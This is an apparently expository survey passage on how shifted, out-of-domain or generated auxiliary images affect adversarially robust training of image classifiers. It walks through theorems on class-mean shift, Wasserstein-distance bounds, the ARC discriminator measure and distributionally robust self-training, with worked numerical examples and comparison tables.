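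It also matters that the irrelevant points have no pattern of their own. Carmon and colleagues note that the result would be similar if these points clustered around another center, as long as that center was nearly unrelated to μ. Real search results can violate this condition. If a search returns many pictures of green tractors and the pseudo-labeler calls nearly all of them frogs, they shift the average for "frog" toward tractors, and adding more such pictures doesn't reduce the shift.

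### Auxiliary classes in the wrong place

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies auxiliary data in which every example belongs to one of the two classes but the class means have shifted. Its model is broader than the one above. The inputs may be a nonlinear function of Gaussian noise, as in many image generators, and the classifier uses features computed from the input rather than the raw input. The classes also need not be symmetric around the origin, so the classifier has an offset b as well as a direction w. It returns the sign of wᵀ(x − b), where x now denotes the features.

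Deng and colleagues estimate a direction and an offset from the labeled data, use them to pseudo-label the auxiliary data, and then compute the mean of each pseudo-labeled group. The final boundary lies halfway between these two means, perpendicular to the line joining them. In the model, the labeled data are used only for pseudo-labeling, so the final boundary is computed from the auxiliary data alone. Deng and colleagues leave the labeled data out of the last step to keep the analysis simple, but in their image experiments they train on both sets together.

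They measure the mismatch by the class-mean shift. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the target class means, and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ the matching auxiliary ones:

$$d_\nu=\frac{\max(s_1,\,s_2)}{g}$$

Here s₁ is the distance from μ₁ to μ̃₁, s₂ is the distance from μ₂ to μ̃₂, and g is the distance between the two auxiliary means. A value of 0.1 means neither class mean has moved by more than a tenth of g.

Deng and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that if d_ν is below a constant c₀, which is at most 1/4, a fixed number of labels and on the order of ε²√d log d auxiliary examples are enough to keep the robust error at or below 1%. Without the auxiliary data, robustness would require that many labeled examples, up to logarithmic factors, so moderately shifted data can replace nearly all the labels. The theorem also requires enough dimensions, a reasonable balance between the two auxiliary classes, noise of order d^{1/4} or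 less in every direction, and a distance of order √d between the auxiliary classes. The appendix version adds that this distance must be sufficiently large. Since c₀ may be smaller than 1/4, the theorem may not cover a shift of 0.2.

Their Theorem 5 concerns large shifts. Over all auxiliary distributions with d_ν of 1/2 or more, the worst-case robust error is at least 49%, so some of these distributions do damage, though not necessarily all. Neither theorem covers d_ν between c₀ and 1/2, and the outcome there is not settled.

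A geometric argument shows why 1/2 is a natural limit. It ignores noise and assumes that the pseudo-labeler has found the exact boundary between the target classes, where every point is equally far from μ₁ and μ₂. If the auxiliary mean μ̃₁ has moved from μ₁ onto this boundary, its distance from μ₂ equals the distance it has moved. The distance from μ₂ to μ̃₂ is how far μ̃₂ has moved. By the triangle inequality, these two shifts add up to at least the distance between μ̃₁ and μ̃₂, so at least one shift is at least half that distance. When d_ν is below 1/2, both auxiliary means therefore stay on their proper sides of the boundary.

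The final boundary behaves similarly. With correct pseudo-labels, each target mean lies on the correct side of it by at least (1/2 − d_ν) times the auxiliary gap, which is positive while d_ν is below 1/2. If both gaps equal 2√d, as in the scaling of Carmon and colleagues, an attack of size ε can reduce this margin by up to ε√d, so the mean is sure to stay on the correct side only if d_ν is below (1 − ε)/2. That limit is 0.3 for ε = 0.4 and 0.25 for ε = 0.5. This sketch ignores noise and wrong pseudo-labels, but it suggests that no single value of d_ν separates helpful shifts from harmful ones, because the limit falls as the attack gets stronger.

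### Moving both classes together

In the simplest shift, every auxiliary point moves by the same amount in the same direction. We measure positions along the line through the two target means, in units of half the distance between them, so the means are at +1 and −1 and the correct boundary is at 0. We again assume that the noise is small on this scale, that the pseudo-labeler's boundary is at 0, and that μ has equal coordinates, so that an attack of size ε moves a point by ε on this line.

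Shifting the auxiliary data to the right by 0.5, a quarter of the gap between the classes, puts the auxiliary means at 1.5 and −0.5 and makes d_ν equal to 1/4. The pseudo-labels are all correct, but the final boundary lies halfway between the auxiliary means, at 0.5. The positive target class, at +1, loses half its margin but is still robust to any attack below 0.5.

A shift of 1, half the gap, puts the auxiliary means at 2 and 0, so d_ν is 1/2 and the negative cluster is centered on the pseudo-labeler's boundary. About half of that cluster is labeled +1 and the rest −1. The positive group then contains the whole cluster at 2 and half of the cluster at 0, so its mean is 4/3. The negative group's mean is 0, which puts the final boundary at 2/3 and leaves the positive target class a margin of 1/3. An attack with ε = 0.25 fails against nearly all of that class's points if the noise is small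 enough, but an attack with ε = 0.4 succeeds against most of them. In the limit of many dimensions, the stronger attack succeeds against every positive example and no negative ones, so the robust error is 50%.

The wrong pseudo-labels help slightly in this case. With true labels, the positive group would have its mean at 2 and the boundary would be at 1, the center of the positive target class, so even the smallest attack would succeed on more than half of that class. A shift just short of 1 leaves the negative cluster far enough from the pseudo-labeler's boundary to get correct labels, so the result is close to the one with true labels. A shift with d_ν slightly below 1/2 can therefore do more damage than one with d_ν exactly 1/2.

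All of this damage comes from the offset. The shift doesn't change the direction from one auxiliary mean to the other, so a classifier that took its direction from the auxiliary data and its offset from the labeled data would avoid the damage. Once the direction is known, the offset is a single number, so estimating it well enough takes only a modest number of labels.

Other shifts show how loosely d_ν is related to the outcome:

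| Change to the auxiliary classes | d_ν | Final boundary (correct: 0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move 0.5 toward the positive side | 0.25 | 0.5 | The positive class loses half its margin |
| Both move 1 toward the positive side | 0.5 | 0.67 | The positive class loses two thirds of its margin |
| Both move sideways, at right angles to the line between the classes | Any value | 0 | None |
| Both move halfway to the midpoint | 0.5 | 0 | Training takes at least four times as many images |
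| The positive class alone moves from 1 to 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Every positive example is misclassified, even without an attack |

A sideways shift, in a direction that doesn't help distinguish the classes, is harmless at any reasonable distance because it affects neither the pseudo-labeler nor the final classifier. For example, if the auxiliary pictures were all brighter than the target pictures but brightness didn't help distinguish the classes, d_ν could be large without making the final classifier worse. Moving both classes halfway toward their midpoint leaves the boundary in place but halves the signal, so it does about as much harm as making half the images irrelevant, plus any harm from the extra wrong pseudo-labels.

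The appendix's proof of Theorem 5 does not quite establish the theorem. Deng and colleagues choose auxiliary classes that differ in a direction v at right angles to μ, so the pseudo-labels are unrelated to the true auxiliary classes. They derive an error of 50%, but they compute it on points centered at v, which are auxiliary points. The same classifier would do well on target points, since the proof also shows that its direction, inherited from the pseudo-labeler, is almost exactly that of μ. The theorem still holds, because the stretched class in the last row of the table provides another example. Its auxiliary means are at 4 and −1, so the pseudo-labels are correct, but the boundary at 1.5 puts the whole positive target class on the wrong side. The error is therefore close to 50% with or without an attack.

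A better method could avoid this failure with the same data. Using the target labels alone, it could detect that the boundary at 1.5 misclassifies one class completely, then discard the auxiliary data or move the boundary.

### Can shifted data be better than target data?

In Deng and colleagues' Theorem 4, which is more surprising, unlabeled data from a shifted distribution yield a robust error no higher than the same amount of unlabeled data from the target distribution would. In their example, every coordinate of the target mean is 2ε and every coordinate of the auxiliary mean is ε, so the auxiliary classes are half as far apart as the target classes. This shift is in the fourth row of the table and has d_ν = 1/2, the value at which Theorem 5 begins to apply. The same d_ν can therefore occur with near-perfect robustness or with total failure on one class, depending on the direction of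 the shift.

The proof starts by asking which direction θ has the lowest robust error. From the error formula, the best θ maximizes

$$\frac{\mu^{\top}\theta-\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\|\theta\|}$$

If every coordinate of μ is larger than ε, the best robust direction is the direction of μ after subtracting ε from each coordinate. An attacker can reduce every coordinate by ε, so a coordinate of 3ε still contributes 2ε after the attack, but a coordinate of 1.1ε contributes only 0.1ε and should get little weight. If the auxiliary mean happens to equal μ with ε subtracted from each coordinate, averaging auxiliary data leads to the best robust direction, whereas averaging target data leads to μ, which is the best direction only when there is no attack. Deng and colleagues compare this effect to regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely.

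In the paper's own example, however, the two directions are the same, because a vector whose entries are all 2ε is just twice one whose entries are all ε. Both averages therefore approach the same classifier, and the theorem's inequality approaches an equality as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow.

With a finite number of examples, target data are better than auxiliary data. They have twice the signal with the same noise, and the pseudo-labeler makes fewer mistakes on them. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, so that each coordinate of the mean is 1 for the target data and 0.5 for the auxiliary data, and all pseudo-labels are correct. With 400 unlabeled examples, the error formula gives a robust error of about 0.16% for the auxiliary data and less than 0.001% for the target data.

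Deng and colleagues also ran a simulation on what they describe as the data from Theorem 4, and report a lower error with shifted data at every ε they tried. They don't give the number of examples, the number of dimensions or how many runs they averaged. For means with equal coordinates, the calculation above suggests a higher error with shifted data, so the reported advantage may come from chance or from a detail of the setup.

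Auxiliary data can have a real advantage over target data when the coordinates of μ are unequal. Suppose that a tenth of them equal 3ε and the rest equal 1.1ε. Averaging target data gives the smaller coordinates too much influence. At a noise level where the resulting classifier has a robust error of 2.3%, subtracting ε from each coordinate of its direction lowers the error to 0.5%. The auxiliary means that produce this new direction have a d_ν of 0.78, far above the value at which the worst case is no better than chance.

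This advantage doesn't require shifted data, though. If ε is known, averaging the target data and subtracting ε from each coordinate gives the same direction. Shifted data are better only when the classifier's weights are chosen without accounting for the attack. Adversarial training accounts for it, so Theorem 4 gives little reason to expect a robust neural network to do better with shifted images than with an equal number from the target distribution.

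### Shared features instead of nearby classes

Auxiliary data may be far from the target data and still reveal which features matter. In an example from Deng and colleagues, eyes, ears and body shape help distinguish both cat breeds and dog breeds, although the useful values of these features differ between the two animals.

Their Theorem 6 covers the case in which only m of the d coordinates distinguish the classes and these m are the same in both distributions, though the sizes of the differences may vary. The method uses no pseudo-labels. A clustering algorithm first splits the auxiliary data into two groups. It alternates between estimating how likely each point is to belong to each group and recomputing the group means, and at each round it sets small differences between the means to zero. The coordinates with nonzero differences at the end are the estimated features. The method then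 deletes all other coordinates from the labeled data and averages what is left.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the number of labeled examples needed for a low robust error falls from order √d to order √m, ignoring ε² and logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000 coordinates, of which m = 100 matter, this is a tenfold reduction. Finding the right coordinates takes many auxiliary examples, because each true difference has to be at least σ√(2m log d/ñ). With σ = 10 and differences of 2, ñ must be at least 46,000. In a simulation with 100 coordinates, of which the first 10 mattered, the method had a lower robust error than self-training at every ε they tried.

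The √d figure comes from a lower bound for class means drawn from a Gaussian distribution, in which practically every coordinate carries some signal. When only m coordinates matter, labeled data alone may be enough to find them. Suppose that the m useful coordinates of μ equal 1, the rest equal 0, and σ is m^{1/4}, which is the same scaling as before with m in place of d. After averaging n labeled examples, the largest of the d noise values is about σ√(2 log d/n). Once n exceeds 8√m log d, this drops below 1/2, and keeping the coordinates above 1/2 picks out the useful ones. For a fixed ε, this is of the same order as the number of labels in Theorem 6. Much of the saving may therefore come from the small number of useful features rather than from the auxiliary data.

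### Which assumptions fail for real images

Theorem 6 depends on a fixed set of useful coordinates. Raw pixels don't provide one, because a deer can stand anywhere in the picture and so almost any pixel may matter. The theorem could still apply to features computed by a network, such as one that responds to antlers wherever they appear. But Deng and colleagues assume that a small change to the input causes only a proportionally small change in every feature. The features of ordinary networks lack this stability, and a stable set that separates the classes well would already solve much of the problem.

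The noise assumptions are also stronger than they look. Theorem 3 requires the spread to be of order d^{1/4} or less in every direction. Deng and colleagues point out that pixel values are bounded, which makes images sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, but bounded values alone guarantee only a spread of order √d. Changes in lighting raise or lower thousands of pixels together, which produces the kind of large, coordinated variation that the theorem rules out. The model of Carmon and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that the noise is independent across coordinates, although neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. Deng and colleagues extend their result to distributions with more frequent extreme values, but this extension requires more auxiliary examples and keeps the limit on the spread.

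The model's classes are also too simple. A class such as "dog" contains many breeds, poses and backgrounds, and its average image is a blur that represents none of them. Two auxiliary sets could have the same class means, and hence the same d_ν, even if one contained photographs and the other drawings. The model also has only two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten, and Deng and colleagues leave the extension to more classes to future work.

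The 1/α² rule probably carries over to neural networks better than the numerical limits on d_ν, at least as a warning, because it depends only on irrelevant examples adding noise without signal. But the averaging classifier gives every example equal influence on a single direction, while a neural network can learn to treat tractors and frogs differently, so irrelevant images could do less harm in practice than the rule implies. They could also do more harm if the pseudo-labeler's mistakes are systematic.

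d_ν is also difficult to use as a practical test because unlabeled images don't come with class means. Someone would have to label a sample of the auxiliary data or rely on pseudo-labels, which are least reliable when the shift is large. The value of d_ν also depends on the features used to measure it. Deng and colleagues show that d_ν is small whenever matching classes are close in Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions instead of their means.

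## Bounds based on the distance between distributions

The Wasserstein distance reflects differences in spread, shape and style that the class-mean shift d_ν does not. Several results use it to bound how much accuracy or robustness can change between the auxiliary and target distributions.

### Moving one distribution onto another

The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its points. Suppose three target images have brightnesses of 1, 2 and 3, and three auxiliary images have brightnesses of 2, 4 and 6. Pairing them in order moves the points by 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2. Pairing them in reverse order moves them by 5, 2 and 1, an average of 2.67. No pairing costs less than 2, because the two average brightnesses differ by 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. In general,

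$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim J}\big[d(x,x')\big]$$

where J ranges over all ways of pairing points from P with points from Q, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two points.

This definition ignores classes. Suppose that every target cat has a brightness of 0.2 and every target dog 0.8, while in the auxiliary data the cats are at 0.8 and the dogs at 0.2. With the labels removed, the two collections are identical and their Wasserstein distance is zero. The conditional Wasserstein distance pairs cats only with cats and dogs only with dogs, then averages over the classes:

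$$\text{cwd}(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[W(D\,|\,y,\;\tilde D\,|\,y)\big]$$

D|y is the distribution of target images in class y, and D̃|y is the distribution of auxiliary images in that class. In the example, every point must move 0.6, so the conditional distance is 0.6.

### From Wasserstein distance to class-mean shift

Proposition 2 of Deng and colleagues turns a limit on the Wasserstein distance into a limit on d_ν. Let G be the distance between the two target class means, and suppose that matching target and auxiliary classes are at most τ apart in Wasserstein distance. If τ is less than half of G, then

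$$d_\nu\le\frac{\tau}{G-2\tau}$$

The proof bounds the numerator of d_ν using the fact that moving points by τ on average moves their mean by at most τ. Each auxiliary mean is therefore within τ of its target mean, so the auxiliary means are at least G − 2τ apart, which bounds the denominator from below.

If τ is G/6, the bound on d_ν is (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, so the positive theorem might apply at distances up to G/6. If the theorem's constant c₀ were 0.1 instead of 1/4, τ would have to be below G/12. If τ is G/4, the bound is 1/2, the value at which the worst-case auxiliary data become useless.

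A large Wasserstein distance does not imply a large d_ν, because in high dimensions many small, harmless differences can add up to a large distance. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates and noise of 10, the class means are 200 apart, so G/6 is about 33. Raising the auxiliary noise from 10 to 10.4 moves neither class mean, so d_ν stays at zero, and the number of auxiliary examples needed rises by only about 8%. But each point's noise vector has a length of about 1,000, and stretching it by 4% moves the point by 40. The Wasserstein distance is therefore about 40, and Proposition 2 guarantees only that d_ν is at most 0.33.

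### How far average robustness can differ

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, bound the change in robustness directly. They define the average robustness of a classifier h as the average distance from an input to the nearest point that h assigns to a wrong class:

$$\text{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\ne y}d(x,x')\Big]$$

An input that h already misclassifies contributes zero. Their Theorem 1 states that if each class has the same share in both distributions, then for every classifier

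$$\big|\text{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\text{Rob}(h,D)\big|\le\text{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof pairs each target image x with an auxiliary image x″ of the same class, choosing the pairs to minimize the average distance between their members. If x′ is the nearest point to x″ that h misclassifies, then x′ is also an adversarial example for x, since x and x″ have the same label, though perhaps not the nearest one. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x″ plus the distance from x″ to x′. Averaging over all pairs shows that robustness on the target data exceeds robustness on the auxiliary data by at most the conditional distance. Swapping the two distributions gives the other half of the inequality. For example, if a pair is 0.3 apart and the auxiliary image's nearest adversarial example is 0.8 away, the target image's nearest one is between 0.5 and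 1.1 away.

The proof fails if the pairing ignores classes. In the example with cats and dogs, a classifier that calls everything below 0.5 a cat has an average robustness of 0.3 on the target data. On the auxiliary data it gets every image wrong, so its average robustness there is zero. The difference of 0.3 is less than the conditional distance of 0.6 but greater than the ordinary distance, which is zero.

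Sehwag and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound based on this distance alone holds for every classifier and every pair of distributions. If every image moves part of the way toward its nearest adversarial example, average robustness falls by exactly the distance moved. This construction depends on the classifier, so they leave open whether some training method always loses much less robustness than the bound allows.

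For a classifier trained only on auxiliary data, the loss from mismatch adds to the usual gap between training and test performance. Mixing in target data reduces the loss from mismatch. If a share p of the training distribution is target data, the bound on this loss falls to (1 − p) times the conditional distance. The training objective used by Sehwag and colleagues gives the real images a weight of 0.4, so the network effectively learns from a distribution that is 40% target data, although they remark that p is usually very small because auxiliary images far outnumber the labeled ones.

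Average robustness is not robust accuracy. If half the images have an adversarial example at distance 0 and half at distance 2, the average is 1, the same as if every image had one at distance 1. Under an attack of size 0.9, robust accuracy is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. The pairing argument does extend to robust accuracy, at a price. If an auxiliary image is safe against attacks of size ε + t and its paired target image is within t of it, the target image is safe against attacks of size ε. By Markov's inequality, at most a share cwd/t of the pairs are more than t apart, so

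$$\text{RA}_{\epsilon}(D)\;\ge\;\text{RA}_{\epsilon+t}(\tilde D)-\frac{\text{cwd}(D,\tilde D)}{t}$$

where RA is robust accuracy at the attack size in the subscript. Suppose ε and t are both 8/255 and the average distance between paired images is 0.8/255. Then robust accuracy on the target data at 8/255 is at most 10 points lower than on the auxiliary data at 16/255. In the ℓ∞ metric, a distance of 0.8/255 means that no pixel value in a typical pair differs by as much as one step.

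Sehwag and colleagues checked Theorem 1 on artificial data. They modeled ten classes as 128-dimensional normal distributions, trained a four-layer convolutional network to be robust on them, and then changed the means and covariances to create a series of auxiliary distributions. They used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances before taking a square root and has an exact formula for normal distributions. It is never smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance, so it gives a looser but still valid bound. The measured differences in average robustness stayed below this bound. The theorem holds for every classifier, so correct measurements had to give this result. The experiment can't show how tight the bound is for photographs.

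### Ranking sources with a robust discriminator

Since the conditional distance is hard to estimate from samples, Sehwag and colleagues propose a substitute, ARC. It measures how well a classifier, called a discriminator, can tell real images from auxiliary ones while an attacker perturbs both. If the two distributions are close, small perturbations are enough to make their images indistinguishable. ARC is the area between the curve of the best possible discriminator's robust accuracy and the 50% that guessing would give:

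$$\text{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\Big(\text{Racc}^*_\epsilon(D,\tilde D)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\epsilon$$

Suppose all real images are at one point and all auxiliary images are at another, a distance of 1 away. The discriminator is always right until ε reaches 0.5, when the attacker can move both images to the midpoint. ARC is therefore 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, a quarter of the distance. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that four times ARC never exceeds the conditional distance. A large ARC therefore means that the distributions are far apart, but they can also be far apart when ARC is small. For example, the cats and dogs with exchanged brightnesses have an ARC of zero because the discriminator isn't given class labels.

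The perturbations are essential because without them, a ResNet-18 distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the output of each of seven image generators with 98.3% to 99.9% accuracy, leaving little difference by which to rank the generators. To estimate ARC, Sehwag and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 discriminator against attacks at each perturbation size, measured its robust accuracy on held-out images, and averaged three runs. They then trained a ten-class ResNet-18 on a million images from each generator alone and measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's test set.

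| Generator | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ARC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 0.06 | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 0.32 | 2.92 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 1.09 | 12.96 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 1.19 | 11.26 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 1.30 | 4.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 1.43 | 12.61 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 1.55 | 4.61 |

DDPM is a diffusion model, and the other six are generative adversarial networks, which are trained against a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a common quality measure that compares features of real and generated images. Lower values of ARC and FID are better.

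ARC ordered all seven generators correctly, which a random ordering would do once in 5,040 tries. FID was off by 1.7 places on average and put StyleGAN ahead of DDPM. This is good evidence that ARC can rank generators, but it comes from one target dataset and one network design, and some generators next to each other in the ranking are only 0.3 to 1.5 points apart in robust accuracy. ARC also predicts the size of these differences poorly. It more than triples from StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP while robust accuracy falls by 1.5 points, but rises by less than a tenth from E2GAN to DiffCrBigGAN while robust accuracy falls by 5.9 points. For ordinary training without attacks, ARC's ranking was only roughly right, with StyleGAN having the second-lowest ARC but the fourth-highest clean accuracy.

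These accuracies date from 2021, and training on diffusion images has since produced higher ones.

### Keeping the boundary out of crowded regions

ARC compares sources but doesn't change how the classifier learns from them. Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, build the Wasserstein distance into training. Their method combines self-training with distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the training data. Such a set of distributions is called a Wasserstein ball. An equivalent form is easier to compute. An attacker may move each input x to any point z but pays γ for each unit of cost c(z, x), so the robust loss is

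$$\phi_\gamma(x,y;\theta)=\sup_{z}\big[L(\theta,z,y)-\gamma\,c(z,x)\big]$$

A higher price γ corresponds to a smaller ball. The training objective for m labeled examples and n auxiliary ones is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_{\gamma'}\big(\tilde x_j,h_\theta(\tilde x_j);\theta\big)$$

The pseudo-label h_θ(x̃_j) comes from the current classifier, as with the online targets of Uesato and colleagues, so no separate pseudo-labeler is necessary.

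For a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1, with squared distance as the cost, the auxiliary loss becomes max(0, 1 − γ′(θᵀx̃)²), which no longer depends on the pseudo-label. The loss is 1 for a point on the decision boundary and falls to zero at a distance of 1/√γ′ on either side, so training pushes the boundary away from places where auxiliary points are dense. This helps if the data satisfy the cluster assumption, which says that each class forms a dense region with few points between the regions.

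In the main proof, however, γ′ is so small that the penalty applies to nearly every point. Its average is then lowest when θ points in the direction along which the auxiliary data vary most. With two symmetric Gaussian classes and equal noise in all directions, that direction is the line through the class means. The line can therefore be found from the auxiliary data, and a few labels are enough to determine which end is positive. In photographs, the direction of greatest variation may have more to do with lighting than with class. Saberi and colleagues extend the result to noise that differs by direction. With such noise, a larger γ′, which penalizes only points near the boundary, can be better, and the bound gets weaker as the noise becomes more uneven.

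Let α be the Wasserstein distance between the target and auxiliary inputs, ignoring labels. (It is not the relevant fraction.) Theorem 4.2 limits the excess error, which is how much more often the classifier errs on unaltered inputs than the best linear classifier does. Without constants, logarithmic terms and factors that depend on the class means and the noise, and with n much larger than m, the bound is

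$$\Big(\frac{d\,\alpha}{m}+\frac{d}{m}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\Big)^{1/4}+\sqrt{\frac1m}$$

where d is the number of dimensions. With labeled data alone, the standard bound is of order √(d/m). The new bound is better if α is at most of order d/m and n is at least of order m²/d. Suppose d is 200 and α is 0.1. If the constants were 1, the advantage would last up to about 2,000 labels, at which point 20,000 auxiliary examples would be necessary. With more labels, the labeled data alone would give the better guarantee, because the shift α does not shrink as labels accumulate. Auxiliary data therefore have to match the target more closely when labels are plentiful.

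In this theory, it takes many unlabeled examples to replace each label, even without any shift. The method needs d/ε labels and d/ε⁶ unlabeled examples to match the excess error ε that d/ε² labels alone would give. For d = 200 and ε = 0.1, again with constants of 1, that means 2,000 labels and 200 million unlabeled examples instead of 20,000 labels.

Theorem 4.1 gives a similar bound for the robust loss φ_γ. Up to constants, it is the labeled-only bound of γ√(d/m) multiplied by √(α + √(d/n)). This factor is 0.45 when α is 0.1, d is 200 and n is 20,000. For a linear classifier with ordinary distance as the cost, φ_γ equals the robust error averaged over all ℓ2 attack sizes from zero to 1/γ, so a low loss does not guarantee high robust accuracy at the largest size.

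Neither theorem requires well-separated classes, unlike the main theorem of Deng and colleagues. Saberi and colleagues point out that they assume nothing about the auxiliary labels, but their theorems do assume that the auxiliary inputs form two symmetric Gaussian clusters with means and noise close to those of the target classes. This is a strong assumption about class structure. A journal version, *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2026), claims the same improvement over √(d/m) and keeps the cluster assumption.

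The experiments measure accuracy on unaltered test data, so they don't test robustness. In a simulation with 200 dimensions, a classifier trained on 10 labels was right 59% of the time. Adding 10,000 unlabeled examples raised this to 82% when they came from the target distribution and to 81% when the class means had moved by half their length in a random direction. With 10,000 labels, accuracy was 83%. The loss from the shift is small because a random direction in 200 dimensions is almost at right angles to the line between the classes, so the shift turns that line by about 27 degrees. A classifier that followed the turned line exactly would be right about 80% of the time.

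In the second experiment, the task was to detect tumors, using labeled images of colon tissue and unlabeled images of lymph nodes. Saberi and colleagues computed features with a ResNet-50 network and trained a smaller network on them. With 50 labels, adding 3,000 lymph-node images raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, and with 300 labels, adding 8,000 raised it from 87% to 90%. Training on 32,000 labels gave 94%. The only baseline was training on labeled data alone, so it's unclear whether the distributionally robust part does better than ordinary self-training. Saberi and colleagues also searched for the best settings, which requires a labeled validation set on top of the training labels.

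### Intersecting two Wasserstein balls

An auxiliary dataset can also make distributionally robust training less pessimistic. With few labeled examples, the Wasserstein ball around them has to be large to contain the true target distribution, so the classifier is also trained to handle many distributions very different from it. A second ball, centered on the auxiliary data, excludes some of these. If its radius is at least the distance from the auxiliary data to the target distribution, the target lies in both balls, and the classifier has to handle only the worst distribution in their intersection.

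Suppose the labeled images have an average brightness of 4 and the first ball has a radius of 2. Every distribution in the ball then has an average brightness between 2 and 6. If the auxiliary images have an average brightness of 7 and the second ball also has a radius of 2, every distribution in it has an average between 5 and 9. Only distributions with an average between 5 and 6 can be in both balls.

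The method suits logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, because the worst attack has an exact formula. For a label y of +1 or −1, the loss under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε is

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y\,\theta^{\top}x+\epsilon\|\theta\|_1)\big)$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss under the worst distribution in the intersection. The attack on individual inputs is separate from the uncertainty about the distribution, so the radius of the balls doesn't have to match ε.

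The main weakness is the second radius, which is hard to choose because it depends on the mismatch between the two distributions, and that is usually unknown. If the radius is too small, the intersection of the two balls may exclude the true distribution or be empty. If it is at least the first radius plus the distance between the two centers, the second ball contains the whole first ball and the auxiliary data contribute nothing.

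The basic version needs labels for the auxiliary data, because its balls contain distributions over images and labels together. Changing a label adds a fixed κ to the cost of moving the image. Pseudo-labels can replace true ones if the radius grows by κe, the cost of correcting them when a share e is wrong. A version without labels can restrict only the distribution of the images. Saberi and colleagues describe a related method, by Frogner and colleagues (2021), that uses unlabeled samples in this way to narrow the set of distributions.

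### Whether the bounds say anything about images

| Result | What must be known | Auxiliary class labels needed? | Use for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 2 of Deng and colleagues | Distance for each class; gap between target means | Yes | No useful limit from pixel distances |
| Theorem 1 of Sehwag and colleagues | Conditional Wasserstein distance | Yes, or pseudo-labels | No useful limit from pixel distances |
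| ARC | Samples from both distributions | No | Ranked seven generators correctly; guarantees nothing |
| Theorems of Saberi and colleagues | Shift α; class means and noise; sample sizes | No | Cover only linear classifiers on Gaussian classes |
| Intersecting balls | A radius for each ball | Yes, or pseudo-labels with a larger radius | Depends on a good estimate of the mismatch |

Theorem 1 of Sehwag and colleagues also applies when pseudo-labels serve as the class labels of the auxiliary images, provided each class still makes up the same share of both distributions. A deer labeled "horse" then has to be matched with a horse from the target distribution, so labeling errors can increase the distance.

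Estimating the distances from samples is a greater obstacle. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, two random points from the same class are about 1,400 apart, seven times the gap between the class means. Two separate samples from one distribution would therefore appear to be about 1,400 apart at any practical sample size, although the true distance is zero.

The same problem arises with real images. Sehwag and colleagues measured the average pixel distance from a generated image to its nearest CIFAR-10 image, which was between 8.96 and 10.10 for the seven generators and 9.34 for DDPM. They don't state the scale, but the values fit ℓ2 distances with pixel values from 0 to 1. The average distance under any pairing of the two samples must be at least this large. The ℓ2 attacks in the same paper have a size of about 0.5, so a sample-based bound would allow a change in average robustness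 many times larger than the attack. Proposition 2 doesn't help either, because keeping d_ν at or below 1/4 with a distance of 9.34 would require target class means at least 56 apart, and an all-black and an all-white image of this size are only 55.4 apart.

The true distance between the distributions may be much smaller, since 50,000 images are a very sparse sample of the possible images. The experiments suggest that pixel distance does not capture what makes generated images useful for robustness, because the nearest-image distances differ by only about 13% across generators whose images produce robust accuracies from 32.4% to 53.1%.

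The theorems of Saberi and colleagues avoid this estimate by assuming a value for α. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 labels, their condition would limit α to about 0.06 if the constants were 1, equivalent to changing a single pixel value by about 16 steps. It would also require about 800,000 auxiliary images. The guarantee would apply only to linear classifiers.

Measuring distance between network features instead of pixels could make these bounds more informative, since two pictures of frogs may have similar features even when their pixels differ. But the attacker still changes pixels, and if a pixel change can produce a feature change up to K times as large, a safety margin of r in feature space guarantees a margin of only r/K in pixel space. A useful bound therefore requires features that are similar for images of the same class and change little under small perturbations.

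## Choosing a source of auxiliary images

Nobody can yet compute an informative distance between two collections of photographs, so researchers mostly compare sources by training models on them. For CIFAR-10, they have tried sources ranging from held-out CIFAR-10 images to raw search results. The studies differ in how many labels they use and how strongly they attack the trained model, and both choices can change the results as much as the source does.

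### Tiny Images compared with held-out CIFAR-10 images

Uesato and colleagues trained with 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabeled images, and varied almost nothing but the source of the unlabeled images. These came either from the rest of the CIFAR-10 training set or from 200,000 Tiny Images selected by a classifier. They used UAT++ in both cases and tested robustness with a 20-step gradient attack at the 8/255 bound. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with labeled images alone, 54.1% with the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images added, and 48.6% with Tiny Images added instead, so Tiny Images provided about three quarters of the gain that CIFAR-10 images did.

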